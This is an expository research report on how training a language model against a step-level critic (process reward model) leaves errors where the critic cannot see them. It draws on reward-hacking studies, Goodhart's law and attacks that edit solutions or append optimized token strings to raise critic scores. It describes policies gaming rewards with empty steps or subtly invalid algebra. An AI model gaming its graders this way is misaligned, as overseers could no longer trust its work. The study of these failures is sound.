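# How training against a step-level critic concentrates reasoning errors where the critic cannot see them

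## Step-level critics and how a model is trained against one

A large language model works through a mathematics problem by writing out its reasoning. Developers improve this reasoning with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a scorer rates the attempts, and an update makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. In many systems the scorer is a short program that compares the final answer with a known one. In others it is a second language model, called a *step-level critic*, that judges each step of the reasoning. The model being trained is called the *policy*.

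The critic is also a trained model, and some of its mistakes follow a pattern. If it regularly accepts a certain kind of error, the policy earns the same reward for that error as for sound reasoning, so training does not discourage it. Other errors lose reward and become rarer. This suggests that the policy's remaining errors should increasingly be ones the critic misses. How developers build and use critics strongly affects whether this happens, and whether the missed errors grow in number or only as a share of all errors.

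### One solution, scored

A step has no natural boundary. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) treat a solution as a list of steps and note that developers identify where steps begin and end with rules, a strict output format or special marker tokens. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained their model to start each step on a new line, so each line is one step.

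Suppose the problem is to find all real x with x² − 2x = 3x − 6. Here is a solution with a critic's scores beside it, both made up for illustration.

| Step | Score |
|---|---|
| Factor both sides: x(x − 2) = 3(x − 2). | 0.98 |
| Divide both sides by x − 2: x = 3. | 0.95 |
| So the solution is x = 3. | 0.96 |

Dividing by x − 2 is invalid because x − 2 is zero when x = 2. Since x = 2 solves the equation, the step loses a solution. It looks like routine algebra, and the critic passes it.

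A critic that scores each step in this way is a *process reward model* (PRM). The score is usually the critic's estimate of the probability that the step is correct, given the problem and the steps before it. To rank whole solutions, Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores, while other developers take the lowest one. The flawed solution scores well under both methods, with 0.89 under the first and 0.95 under the second.

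If the question instead asked for the largest real x, the same working would give the right answer, 3. The division would still be unjustified, and the answer would be right only because the lost root happens to be the smaller one. A program that checks only final answers would give the solution full marks.

Real critics make comparable mistakes. Lightman and colleagues show three wrong solutions that their largest PRM failed to catch. In one, about two dog walkers' pay, the model had to simplify −16x + 48x − 4x² = 12x. It moved the 12x to the left-hand side but also kept it on the right, so it got 2 instead of 5. Another solution undercounts the favourable cases in a probability problem by a factor of two. These examples are hand-picked, so they show what sort of error the PRM can miss but not how often it does.

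### Where the labels come from

A PRM learns from solutions whose steps already carry labels, and it inherits whatever the labels leave out.

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people label the steps by hand. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. Labelers marked each step positive, negative or neutral. Neutral covered ambiguous cases, including subtly misleading steps. The researchers counted neutral as positive when they scored solutions, though this choice made little difference to performance.

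In the main phase of the work, labelers stopped at the first negative step, so later steps have no label. *AutoPRM* (2024) describes another convention, used for baseline critics, in which annotators find the first significant error and every later step counts as incorrect, even if it follows validly from the steps before it.

The larger gap in PRM800K comes from the choice of solutions. Lightman and colleagues mostly showed labelers solutions that their current PRM rated highly but that reached a wrong answer. This helps find the critic's weak points because, barring grading errors, the critic must have misjudged at least one step in each solution. But it only finds errors that change the final answer. About 14% of the solutions in the dataset end correctly, so labelers seldom saw anything like the "largest x" version of the example. Labelers also miss errors. To join the main phase, they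 had to agree with the researchers' labels on at least 75% of screening questions. An error that most labelers miss enters the data as a correct step, and the critic learns to accept it.

Human labels are expensive, so in *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) generated labels automatically. They cut a solution off after a given step, had another model, the completer, finish it N times, and compared the N final answers with the known one. The "hard" estimate labels the step good if at least one continuation reaches the right answer, and the "soft" estimate labels it with the fraction that do. They trained their critic on hard labels with N = 8.

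This procedure measures whether the completer can still reach the right answer from a step, not whether the step is valid. In the "largest x" problem, nearly every continuation from the faulty division ends at 3, so the division gets a good label. In the "all x" problem, most continuations will miss x = 2, but a single one that goes back and tests it is enough for a good hard label. Sampling more continuations makes these false positives more likely. If a flawed step leads to the right answer one time in ten, it gets a good hard label 34% of the time with four continuations and 57% of the time with eight. Wang and colleagues compared hard labels with their own manual labels for 160 steps. With their largest completer, the hard labels were 86% accurate at N = 4, but accuracy fell as N rose further, which they attributed to false positives. A valid step on a hard problem can also get a bad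 label if the completer never reaches the right answer from it.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) lists right answers reached by invalid paths among the known limits of this method. The labels are still useful. In Wang and colleagues' own tests on competition mathematics, a critic trained on them picked better solutions than one trained on PRM800K, though the automatic dataset was four times larger and came from models closer to the ones under test.

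Step labels can also come from a strong language model or from formal software. *PRO-Step* (2026) used a language model to label steps for a system that answers questions by searching documents. The research team relabelled 50 of the system's trajectories by hand and agreed with 84% of the model's labels. When the team compared the labels with a frontier model's, agreement beyond chance was 0.82 for answer steps (1 would be perfect) and 0.12 for intermediate reasoning steps. The low figure may not carry over to algebra, because reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the audit and were judged on whether they added useful information, which is vaguer than whether they were valid. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) used Z3, an automated logic solver, to check each step of logic problems. Those labels do indicate validity, but the method only works for steps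 that someone can state in a formal language.

### Scoring critics and generative critics

The PRMs of Lightman and of Wang are scoring critics. They read the solution and output a probability for each step, with no visible reasoning in between. A *generative critic* writes an analysis before giving its verdict. For the division by x − 2, it could examine the case x = 2, or it might write that dividing both sides by a common factor is standard algebra and pass the step.

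Usage varies. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) calls a critic "generative" even though it only predicts a verdict token, which makes it a scoring critic in this report's terms.

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), another survey, collects nine comparisons from two research groups in which both kinds of critic start from the same base model. The generative critic, which writes an analysis, led to higher final-answer accuracy in all nine, by 2 to 9 percentage points, but it takes more compute to run. In all of these comparisons, the critic chose among or steered the outputs of a fixed model, so they don't show how well generative critics hold up when a policy trains against them.

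### The training loop

In each round of training, the policy samples solutions to a batch of problems, and the critic scores their steps. A rule for *credit assignment* turns those scores into a reward for each step, for example by adding them up or taking the lowest. An algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization, which limits how far a single update can move the model) then raises the probability of tokens that led to more reward than expected and lowers the probability of the rest. The update includes no separate check of the algebra, so if the division by x − 2 scores 0.95 and a careful split into cases scores 0.93, training favours the division.

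The quantity that the policy learns to maximize, in the form that Gao and colleagues give, is the average over sampled solutions of

α · (sum of step scores) + C − β · log(π / π₀)

where C is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, π is the probability that the current policy gives to the solution, and π₀ is the probability under the model that training started from. The weights α and β set the balance.

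C is a *verifiable reward*, meaning that a program computes it by a fixed check. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) contrasts it with a PRM, which is a learned verifier and so makes gaming possible again. The contrast is fair, but the fixed check prevents gaming only of the final answer, as the "largest x" problem shows. Developers still add critics because a verifiable reward needs a known answer and doesn't show which step went wrong.

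The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty for drift, which is meant to keep the policy near the kind of text the critic was trained on. Pan and colleagues report that this penalty alone does not prevent the policy from exploiting the critic, and its small size suggests why. Wang and colleagues set β to 0.04. At that value, a solution that the policy has become twice as likely to write loses 0.04 × log 2, or about 0.03, from its reward, which is very little when step scores run from 0 to 1. A solution whose probability rises from one in a million to one in two loses about 0.5. The penalty therefore mainly reduces the reward for strange text that the starting model almost never produced, and hardly affects a familiar slip that becomes somewhat more common.

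Developers can also use a critic without training the model against it. In *best-of-N*, a fixed model writes N solutions and the one the critic scores highest becomes the output. Lightman and colleagues deliberately left out reinforcement learning and tested their PRM only with best-of-N, for N up to 1,860. It picked a solution with the right final answer for 78.2% of the test problems. This is good evidence that a step-level critic can find correct solutions among many samples, but it does not show what happens when the samples come from a policy trained against the critic. *Optimization pressure* is how far selection or training has pushed outputs toward what the critic scores highly, and it grows with N and with the length of training.

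### Three claims that people run together

A *blind spot* is a type of error that a given critic systematically accepts. For example, if a critic misses most divisions by an expression that may be zero, the policy can learn to make that error. If the critic instead missed one error in twenty purely at random, the policy could not learn to make the missed ones, because nothing about an error would predict that it would pass.

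*Reward hacking* means raising the reward a model is trained on without improving what that reward was meant to measure, or while harming it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The term covers very different behaviour, so saying that a model hacks its reward can mean at least three separate things. Pan and colleagues list meaningless repetition, steps that are too few or too short, and correct answers reached through faulty logic.

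The crudest failure is that training produces *degenerate exploits*, outputs that score well without a serious attempt at the problem and are easy to spot at a glance. Gao and colleagues, for example, trained a small model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, on scores from a process reward model (PRM) together with a verifiable reward. It learned to write long strings of tiny steps, such as "Solve", and eventually single words and emoji. The emptiest steps scored only 0.12 to 0.20, but the reward added up the step scores, so every extra step raised the total.

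A separate claim is that training produces more *subtle errors*, which are wrong or unjustified steps that the critic accepts in a serious attempt. If this is true, the policy would, for example, divide by expressions that might be zero more often after training than before.

The weakest claim is that training removes the errors the critic catches and doesn't affect the others. The critic then misses most of the errors that remain, even though no type of error has become more common.

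Invented numbers make the difference between these last two plain. Take 1,000 serious solutions with at most one error each.

| | Errors the critic catches | Errors it misses | Share of errors missed | Flawed solutions among those it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 10 | 20% | 1.0% |
| After, if only the mix changes | 4 | 10 | 71% | 1.0% |
| After, if subtle errors multiply | 4 | 25 | 86% | 2.5% |

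In both "after" rows, the policy makes fewer errors overall than it did at the start, but those errors are concentrated in the critic's blind spot. If only the mix of errors changes, the critic's approval is as reliable as before, though the critic is less useful for finding the errors that remain. If subtle errors become more numerous, its approval also becomes less reliable. The share of errors missed is not enough to distinguish these cases. A study would also need error counts from before and after training, made by something other than the critic that supplied the reward.

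Reports of training runs rarely include such counts, and indirect evidence is easy to over-interpret. Wang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, against their critic, and the model's accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 28.6% to 33.0%. Before training, letting the critic choose among 256 solutions was more accurate than a simple majority vote on a 500-problem test, 37.3% to 35.1%. After training, it was less accurate, 41.1% to 42.3%. This would be expected if the remaining errors were the ones the critic misses. Wang and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that the model had become too strong for the critic. Their results for a second reward model, which judges whole solutions and was not used in this training, give that explanation some support. It also went from beating the majority vote (36.4% to 35.1%) to losing to it (41.3% to 42.3%). However, it started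 from the same base model as the critic, so the two may well miss the same errors.

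## Why selection by a critic leaves the errors it misses

A critic can change the mix of a policy's errors without any training at all. Suppose the policy makes several types of error, at most one per solution. Type i appears in a fraction pᵢ of its solutions, and the critic rejects a fraction dᵢ of those. If developers keep only the solutions that the critic accepts, type i makes up this share of the errors that remain:

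pᵢ(1 − dᵢ) / Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − dⱼ)

The sum runs over all types of error. If the critic catches every type equally often, the factors (1 − d) cancel and the mix of errors stays the same. Otherwise, the types it catches least often make up a larger share of the errors that remain.

Suppose 80% of a policy's solutions are correct, 18% contain errors of a type the critic catches 90% of the time (visible errors), and 2% contain errors of a type it never catches (invisible errors). Suppose also that the critic never rejects correct work. Out of every 100 solutions, 1.8 with visible errors and 2 with invisible errors survive on average. Invisible errors rise from 10% of all errors to 53%, although their number hasn't changed.

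Gutiérrez (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks*, works out a version for several critics that share a blind spot. Let w be the fraction of claims that are wrong and c the fraction of wrong claims in the shared blind spot. Each of m critics independently catches a fraction s of the other wrong claims. If every flagged error then disappears, the remaining error rate is

w[c + (1 − c)(1 − s)^m]

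With the numbers above, one critic leaves 3.8% of claims wrong, two leave 2.2% and three leave 2.0%. Adding more critics cannot reduce this share below w × c, which is 2%, so how much another critic helps depends on how much its blind spot differs from the others'.

### Training as reweighting

Reinforcement learning does something similar by degrees. The objective in the previous section was the average reward minus β times a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Leave out the final-answer check for now, and write r(y) for the critic's score for a whole solution y. The policy that maximizes the objective is then

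π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where π₀ is the starting model and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies the old probability of each solution by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read this as an update on evidence, with the starting model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

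*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the full proof. For any policy π, the objective equals β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). Only the KL term depends on π, and it is zero exactly when π equals π*. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the same formula holds for learned and programmed rewards. Filtering is the special case in which the factor is 1 for accepted solutions and 0 for rejected ones.

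Now let the critic give 0.9 to correct work, 0.1 to visible errors and 0.9 to invisible errors, with β at 0.2.

| | Before | Score | Before × exp(score/0.2) | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80% | 0.9 | 72.0 | 97.2% |
| Visible errors | 18% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4% |
| Invisible errors | 2% | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.4% |

The training run is successful by ordinary standards, since total error falls from 20% to about 2.8%. But the share of errors that are invisible to the critic rises from 10% to about 86%.

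Training changes the ratio between the probabilities of any two solutions by a factor of exp((difference in score)/β). Correct work and invisible errors have the same score here, so there are 40 correct solutions for every invisible error both before and after training. Training moves probability from visible errors to the other two groups in proportion to their shares, so invisible errors rise from 2% of the output to at most 2/82, or 2.4%, however strong the training is.

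That changes if the critic slightly prefers the invisible errors. Suppose it gives them 1.0 and leaves the other scores alone.

| β | Total error, invisible errors scored 0.9 | Total error, invisible errors scored 1.0 | Invisible errors as a share of output, scored 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 20% | 2% |
| 1 | 11% | 11% | 2.4% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 4.3% | 4% |
| 0.05 | 2.4% | 16% | 16% |
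| 0.02 | 2.4% | 79% | 79% |

A lower β means more optimization pressure. With the tie, more pressure never makes the policy worse. With a gap of 0.1, the policy first improves and then gets worse as β falls, and below about 0.043 it makes more errors than it did at the start. So uneven detection is enough to change the mix of errors, but errors can become more common relative to correct work only if some of them score higher than correct work does.

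Even a small difference in score can favor an error. The faulty division by x − 2 scored only 0.02 higher than a careful split into cases, but at β = 0.02 that difference multiplies the odds of the faulty version by e, about 2.7.

Invisible errors can become more common even when their average score is the same as that of correct solutions, because the formula acts on individual solutions. If half of the invisible errors score 1.0 and the other half 0.8, their average equals the 0.9 that correct solutions score. Invisible errors then make up about 9% of the output at β = 0.05 and about 65% at β = 0.02, and nearly all of them come from the higher-scoring half. A researcher who compared only the mean scores of correct and incorrect solutions would miss this increase.

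Best-of-N has the same weakness. If every invisible error scores 1.0 and correct work scores 0.9, the critic picks an invisible error whenever the batch contains one. It picks one 18% of the time with N = 10 and 87% with N = 100. Total error is lowest with N = 3, at about 6.5%.

### Problems the policy cannot solve

So far the example has treated all solutions as one pool. But the policy answers one problem at a time, and the reweighting formula applies to each problem separately.

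Suppose the policy always solves 80 problems out of 100 and never solves the other 20. On those 20, 90% of its attempts contain visible errors and 10% contain invisible ones. Overall, its output is 80% correct, 18% visibly wrong and 2% invisibly wrong, as before. With the tied scores and β at 0.2, training leaves total error at 20%, because the policy has no correct solutions to the hard problems to shift toward. Invisible errors replace visible ones instead, rising from 2% of the output to 17%, even though no error outscores correct work. The rule about amounts therefore holds only where the policy has some correct solutions to the same problem.

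In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found a related pattern in code. They studied a model that keeps writing solutions until one passes a verifier, in this case the unit tests from HumanEval, a benchmark of small programming tasks. They then used HumanEval+, which adds many hidden tests, to check which passing solutions were correct. Most models wrote 200 solutions to each task.

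Resampling until a solution passes the verifier cannot make passing solutions more likely to be correct. If 80% of a model's passing solutions to a task are correct, its accuracy on that task cannot exceed 80%, however many attempts it gets. Stroebl and colleagues found that this limit was lower for weaker models, so many of them could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. The pattern was similar on a second benchmark, MBPP+.

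The rate of false positives, meaning wrong solutions that pass, also rose with the number of attempts, even though each attempt is independent of the last. It rose because easy tasks drop out after an attempt or two, so the later attempts go to hard tasks, where most of the solutions that pass may be wrong.

The values measured for Llama 3.1 8B show how strong this effect can be. About 58% of tasks were easy, with 87% of attempts correct, and 42% were hard, with 13% correct. The tests rejected 75% of wrong solutions and no correct ones. These values imply that about 16% of the solutions accepted on a first attempt are wrong. If the model retries each task until a solution passes, the figure rises to 28% overall and 63% on the hard tasks.

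When the penalty for accepting a wrong solution was four times the benefit of accepting a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared, even if computation was free. With larger penalties, it was sometimes zero.

They also read ten false positives by hand. Most had a slip in logic or mishandled an unusual input. One function, meant to return the positive numbers in a list, also converted them to integers. The ordinary tests missed this because they contained only integers. These are subtle errors in serious attempts. The experiment didn't train the models against these tests, so it shows the effect of selection alone. However, the effect came largely from tasks with poor tests, and code checked by human-written tests is quite different from mathematics checked by a learned critic.

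*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* is closer to that case. It examines search in which a verifier, sometimes a process reward model, decides which lines of reasoning to continue, and it tests two 7-billion-parameter models on two mathematics benchmarks. Guided search beat plain repeated sampling when there were few samples, but its lead shrank as the number grew, and eventually it did worse. The paper attributes this to verifier failures. But the search cannot recover a path that the verifier wrongly drops, so the result combines the effects of rejecting good work and accepting bad work.

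### Goodhart's law and its variants

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone relies on them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this happens, and each has a counterpart in training against a critic.

In *regressional* Goodhart, the measure equals the goal plus noise. Picking the highest scores then picks good solutions and lucky ones together, so the winners are worse than their scores suggest. If both quality and noise follow a normal distribution, expected quality rises by

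Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

for each extra point of score. With equal variances, half of every gain is real. Progress is slower than it looks, but more selection still helps.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection pushes outputs into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. The policy in the previous section that ended up writing single words and emoji is a fair example, because a critic trained on ordinary solutions has little basis for judging such text.

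In *causal* Goodhart, the measure and the goal are correlated, but changing the measure doesn't change the goal. Careful solvers often write a line that checks their answer, so a critic may learn to reward such lines. A policy can then learn to write them without checking its answer.

*Adversarial* Goodhart involves a second agent with its own goals. One form is the cobra effect, named after the story that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed them. Training against a critic resembles the bounty more than sabotage, because the developers tie the policy's reward to the critic's score.

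Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse in the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy under optimization. The example with tied scores fits this definition because the share of errors that receive a low score falls from 90% before training to 14% afterwards, even though accuracy rises from 80% to 97%.

Later work has shown that the distribution of the critic's errors matters. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also start from a measure that equals the goal plus an error. Normally distributed errors do little damage. But if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that very large errors are common, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest scores, and selecting harder makes the results worse.

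A single step score can't have such a tail because it lies between 0 and 1, whereas a sum of step scores has no fixed upper limit. But even a bounded score can ruin the policy. In the example above, a gap of 0.1 was enough to do so at low β, because correct work could not score higher.

Another problem is that these simple models treat a blind spot as noise that is independent of the solution's content, when a blind spot depends on that content. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) presents a formalisation without the independence assumption.

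### When a reward is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when optimizing a proxy reward could lower the true reward. They call a pair of rewards *hackable* if some policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms of equal value. If its owner rewards it only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone earns more than cleaning the other two rooms, even though those two are worth more together. If the owner rewards it for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy never ranks a less valuable result above a more valuable one. This proxy leaves out the kitchen, but the kitchen alone is never worth more than a difference in the rewarded rooms.

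This second case assumes that the robot either always cleans a room or never does. Skalse and colleagues show that almost every proxy is hackable once the policy can choose at random, for example by cleaning a room 30% of the time. The only exceptions are proxies that rank all policies as the true reward does, and rewards that are constant. This is because expected reward is linear in how often the policy does each thing, so if two non-constant rewards rank policies differently, some small change in those frequencies will raise one and lower the other.

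Language models sample their steps, so a critic with any blind spot is hackable in this sense. With the scores from the tied example, a policy that makes visible errors in 10% of its steps averages 0.82, while a less accurate policy that makes invisible errors in 15% of its steps averages 0.9.

This result shows that a harmful pair of policies exists, but leaves open whether training would ever lead from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues call their definitions conservative and suggest studying proxies that are safe under limited optimization.

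Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less strict definition in 2024, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. A proxy that correlates with the true reward on the starting policy's outputs is hackable if the policy that maximizes the proxy earns less true reward than the starting policy. This comes close to the dividing line in the reweighting example. If invisible errors score 1.0, the policy that maximizes the critic's score produces only those errors and is never correct. If they tie with correct work, reweighting the starting model under ever greater pressure leads to a policy that is 97.6% correct.

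### Overoptimization curves

The best-known measurements of this effect come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Because human judgments are expensive, the researchers replaced them with those of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the gold model. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of these comparisons. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold model's score.

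The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score went on rising. Let d be the square root of the KL distance between the optimized policy and the starting one. The gold score, measured from the starting policy's level, closely followed

R = d(a − b·d) for best-of-N

R = d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. (The paper calls them α and β, but β already has a meaning here.) Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = a/(2b) for best-of-N and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. The best-of-N curve is back at its starting level at d = a/b, twice the distance of the peak. The researchers chose that formula from data with N up to 1,000, then tested it successfully with N up to 60,000.

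Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so the gold score took longer to fall. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Policy size made surprisingly little difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

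Adding a KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at any given distance. It had the same effect as stopping early, though Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn that this result may depend on their training settings. The result fits the reweighting formula, in which β determines how far the policy moves but doesn't affect which solutions the critic prefers.

They link a to regressional Goodhart and b mainly to extremal Goodhart. They did not expect to see adversarial Goodhart, because they thought their models were too weak for it, and they caution that the curves may not hold for strong enough models.

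The curves have the same shape as the example with a score gap, and for a similar reason. If the gold score falls while the proxy score rises, the policy must be moving toward answers that the proxy rates higher and the gold model rates lower. We can't tell from average scores whether those answers are padded or strange, or plausible but mistaken. In other experiments the researchers had seen optimized policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better, which suggests that at least some of the drop in gold score comes from crude faults such as padding. The tasks were general instructions and the proxies judged whole answers, so the fitted constants don't carry over to step-level critics.

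In a more recent survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim about blind spots. They argue that any practical reward compresses a complicated goal into a simple score, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument can receive the same score, as in the tie from the first example. They also argue that optimization pushes policies into such blind spots because high reward is easier to get there.

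The reweighting formula alone does not support that last step, because it favors neither of two arguments with the same score. If bad arguments gain an advantage from being easier to produce, it must come from something else. For instance, they may be more common than good ones in the starting model's output, as on the 20 unsolved problems. They may also be easier for the training algorithm to find and reinforce, or they may be shorter in a system that penalizes length. Each explanation is plausible, but a study would need to show which one is at work.

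### Three assumptions

The argument assumes that the policy can reach the invisible errors. The formula multiplies each solution's starting probability, so a solution that starts at zero stays there. Exact zeros are unlikely. Gutiérrez proves that if some reference text contains errors, any model at a finite KL divergence from that text must give errors a positive probability. But that probability may be so small that the errors are never sampled in training. Suppose the only invisible errors occur once in a million solutions and outscore correct work by 0.1. Even at β = 0.02, the best policy would produce them only about 0.02% of the time. If a training run drew half a million solutions at the starting rate, there would be a 61% chance that none contained such an error.

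Like the KL penalty, this favours familiar mistakes over unusual exploits, but it doesn't rule out the exploits. An unusual exploit is a greater danger when a series of small, rewarded changes leads to it, as happened with the policy that ended up writing emoji.

The critic must also stay fixed. If developers retrain it partway through, some invisible errors become visible, and the calculation starts again with new detection rates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton estimated the benefit from their own formula. If training covers the total distance d in k equal stages, with a fresh reward model for each, the final gold score should be higher by

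b · d · log k

Retraining would thus reduce the loss they associate with b, but not the regressional part. They derived this from the fitted curve under simplifying assumptions and did not run the experiment. Wang, Tian and colleagues are less optimistic and argue that the policy and evaluator often end up with the same blind spots as the two adapt to each other.

Finally, the derivation assumes that no other signal penalizes the errors the critic misses. In mathematics, a check on the final answer often does. In the earlier example, invisible errors score 1.0 and make up 2% of solutions. If three quarters of them lead to a wrong answer, and a program adds 1 to the reward whenever the answer is right, then at β = 0.05 the errors with wrong answers almost disappear, and invisible errors end up at about 4% of the output instead of 16%. At β = 0.02 they still reach 48%, all of them in solutions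 with the right answer. The check reduces the number of errors that go unpenalized, but the critic still favors those that remain, such as the division by x − 2 in the "largest x" problem.

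## Tests that attack or search against a fixed critic

The argument about selection depends on critics having blind spots. Researchers can look for these without training a policy. They keep the critic fixed, either change its input or use it to choose among many candidates, and check which mistakes still score well.

### Editing the solutions

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, built the test set PRM-BiasBench from ProcessBench, a collection of solutions in which people have marked where the errors are. They used GPT-4o to make eight kinds of edit. Four change only the wording, so a good critic's score should hardly change. The other four remove the question or put something wrong into the input. One of these changes the numbers in the problem but not in the solution. For example, a man who walks 3 miles to work five times a week now walks 8 miles seven times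 a week. Another adds an assumption that nothing in the problem supports, such as that two unknowns are both greater than 20.

Two 7-billion-parameter PRMs scored the edited solutions. Skywork's PRM estimates the chance of reaching the right answer, and the solution's score is the score of its last step. Qwen's PRM looks for the first error, so the solution's score is the lowest score of any step.

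| Edit | Mean change, Qwen | Mean change, Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Fewer words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Another problem's question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unsupported assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| No question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Changes in wording have little effect on either critic. The two differ most on the unsupported assumption, which is the edit closest to a subtle error.

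Qwen's average change of −0.78 combines many corrupted solutions that lost nearly the whole score with many others that lost almost nothing. If every change had been exactly −1 or 0, 22% of the solutions would have kept their original score. So even the stricter critic passes a fair number of these errors. The averages don't show whether the errors it passes have enough in common to form a blind spot.

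Skywork's small drop may come partly from its training target. An idle assumption often leaves the calculation and the answer intact, so it should barely lower the score from a critic that predicts success. A policy trained on Skywork's score would still lose very little by making such assumptions. The comparison between the columns is also rough, because a score can't drop by more than its starting value. Qwen's average score for the originals in the changed-numbers test must have been at least 0.85, whereas Skywork's may have started lower.

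The paper contradicts itself on swapped questions. According to its text, Skywork's score typically falls by about 0.8 and Qwen's mostly stays the same. But in its summary table, used above, Qwen has the larger average drop, and Skywork's change has a mean of −0.20 and a standard deviation of only 0.25, which is hard to reconcile with a typical fall of 0.8. The paper is also inconsistent about unsupported assumptions. According to one caption, Qwen misses them, but in both the text and the table, Qwen penalizes many of them heavily.

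Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs work as "fluency detectors" rather than verifiers of reasoning. I think their own table counts against the strong version of this claim, because changing the numbers in a question leaves the solution just as fluent, yet Qwen's score falls by 0.85. The safer conclusion is that each critic catches some kinds of error much better than others, and the two have different weak points.

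### Agreement with the question

An earlier study, *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025), sampled 32 solutions to each problem and measured how much altering the input shifted a Skywork PRM's scores. Removing the question shifted them least. Pairing the solution with another problem's question shifted them more, and changing the numbers in the question or cutting the solution down to its final answer also had large effects.

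They then gave critics an altered input and had them choose the best of several solutions. The table gives average accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks for two of their pairings.

| What the critic saw | Qwen2.5-Math-7B solutions, Skywork 1.5B PRM, N = 16 | Llama 3.2 1B solutions, Llama 3.1 8B PRM, N = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one solution, no selection) | 64.4% | 24.8% |
| Question and full solution | 66.5% | 33.0% |
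| Solution without the question | 66.1% | 31.1% |
| Question and first half of the solution | 64.6% | 29.7% |
| Solution with another problem's question | 65.4% | 23.2% |

In the Llama pairing, about three quarters of the gain from selection remains when the critic's input omits the problem. With a wrong question in the input, accuracy falls slightly below that of a single unselected solution.

Xu and colleagues infer from this that reward models check whether a solution is internally consistent, not whether it follows from the question. But solutions usually restate the numbers and the goal, so a critic can often infer the problem from the solution alone. The effect of wrong questions also shows that these critics use the question when they have it. With the 7-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, swapping the question cut best-of-16 accuracy from 67.4% to below 65%, so that critic detects at least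 some mismatches, whichever of Tiwari and colleagues' accounts is right.

The two studies still support the narrower claim that these critics rely heavily on whether the parts of the input agree with each other. This would help explain why they miss an error like the division by x − 2, which agrees with the lines around it and only leaves out a case. Neither study tested omitted cases directly, so this explanation is a guess.

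### Optimized strings

Edits like these test a critic on mistakes that someone thought of in advance. Tiwari and colleagues also searched for inputs that raise the score as far as possible. They used the critic's gradients to find a string of tokens that raised its average score on eight flawed solutions to problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. They then added the same string to eight solutions from AIME 2025 that they had not used in the search.

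| Critic | AIME 2025 score, no string | With 1 token | With 50 tokens | With 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 0.305 | 0.335 | 0.529 | 0.924 |
| Skywork 7B | 0.320 | 0.261 | 0.389 | 0.377 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.287 | 0.309 | 0.282 | 0.245 |

One fixed string of 100 tokens, mostly formatting tokens and connectives such as "Therefore" and "Thus", raises the smallest critic's score by 0.62, roughly tripling it, on problems the string was not fitted to. The larger Skywork model's score barely changes, and Qwen's falls slightly. With eight problems on each side and no margins of error, the changes for the two larger critics could easily be noise, but the smallest critic's change is less likely to be.

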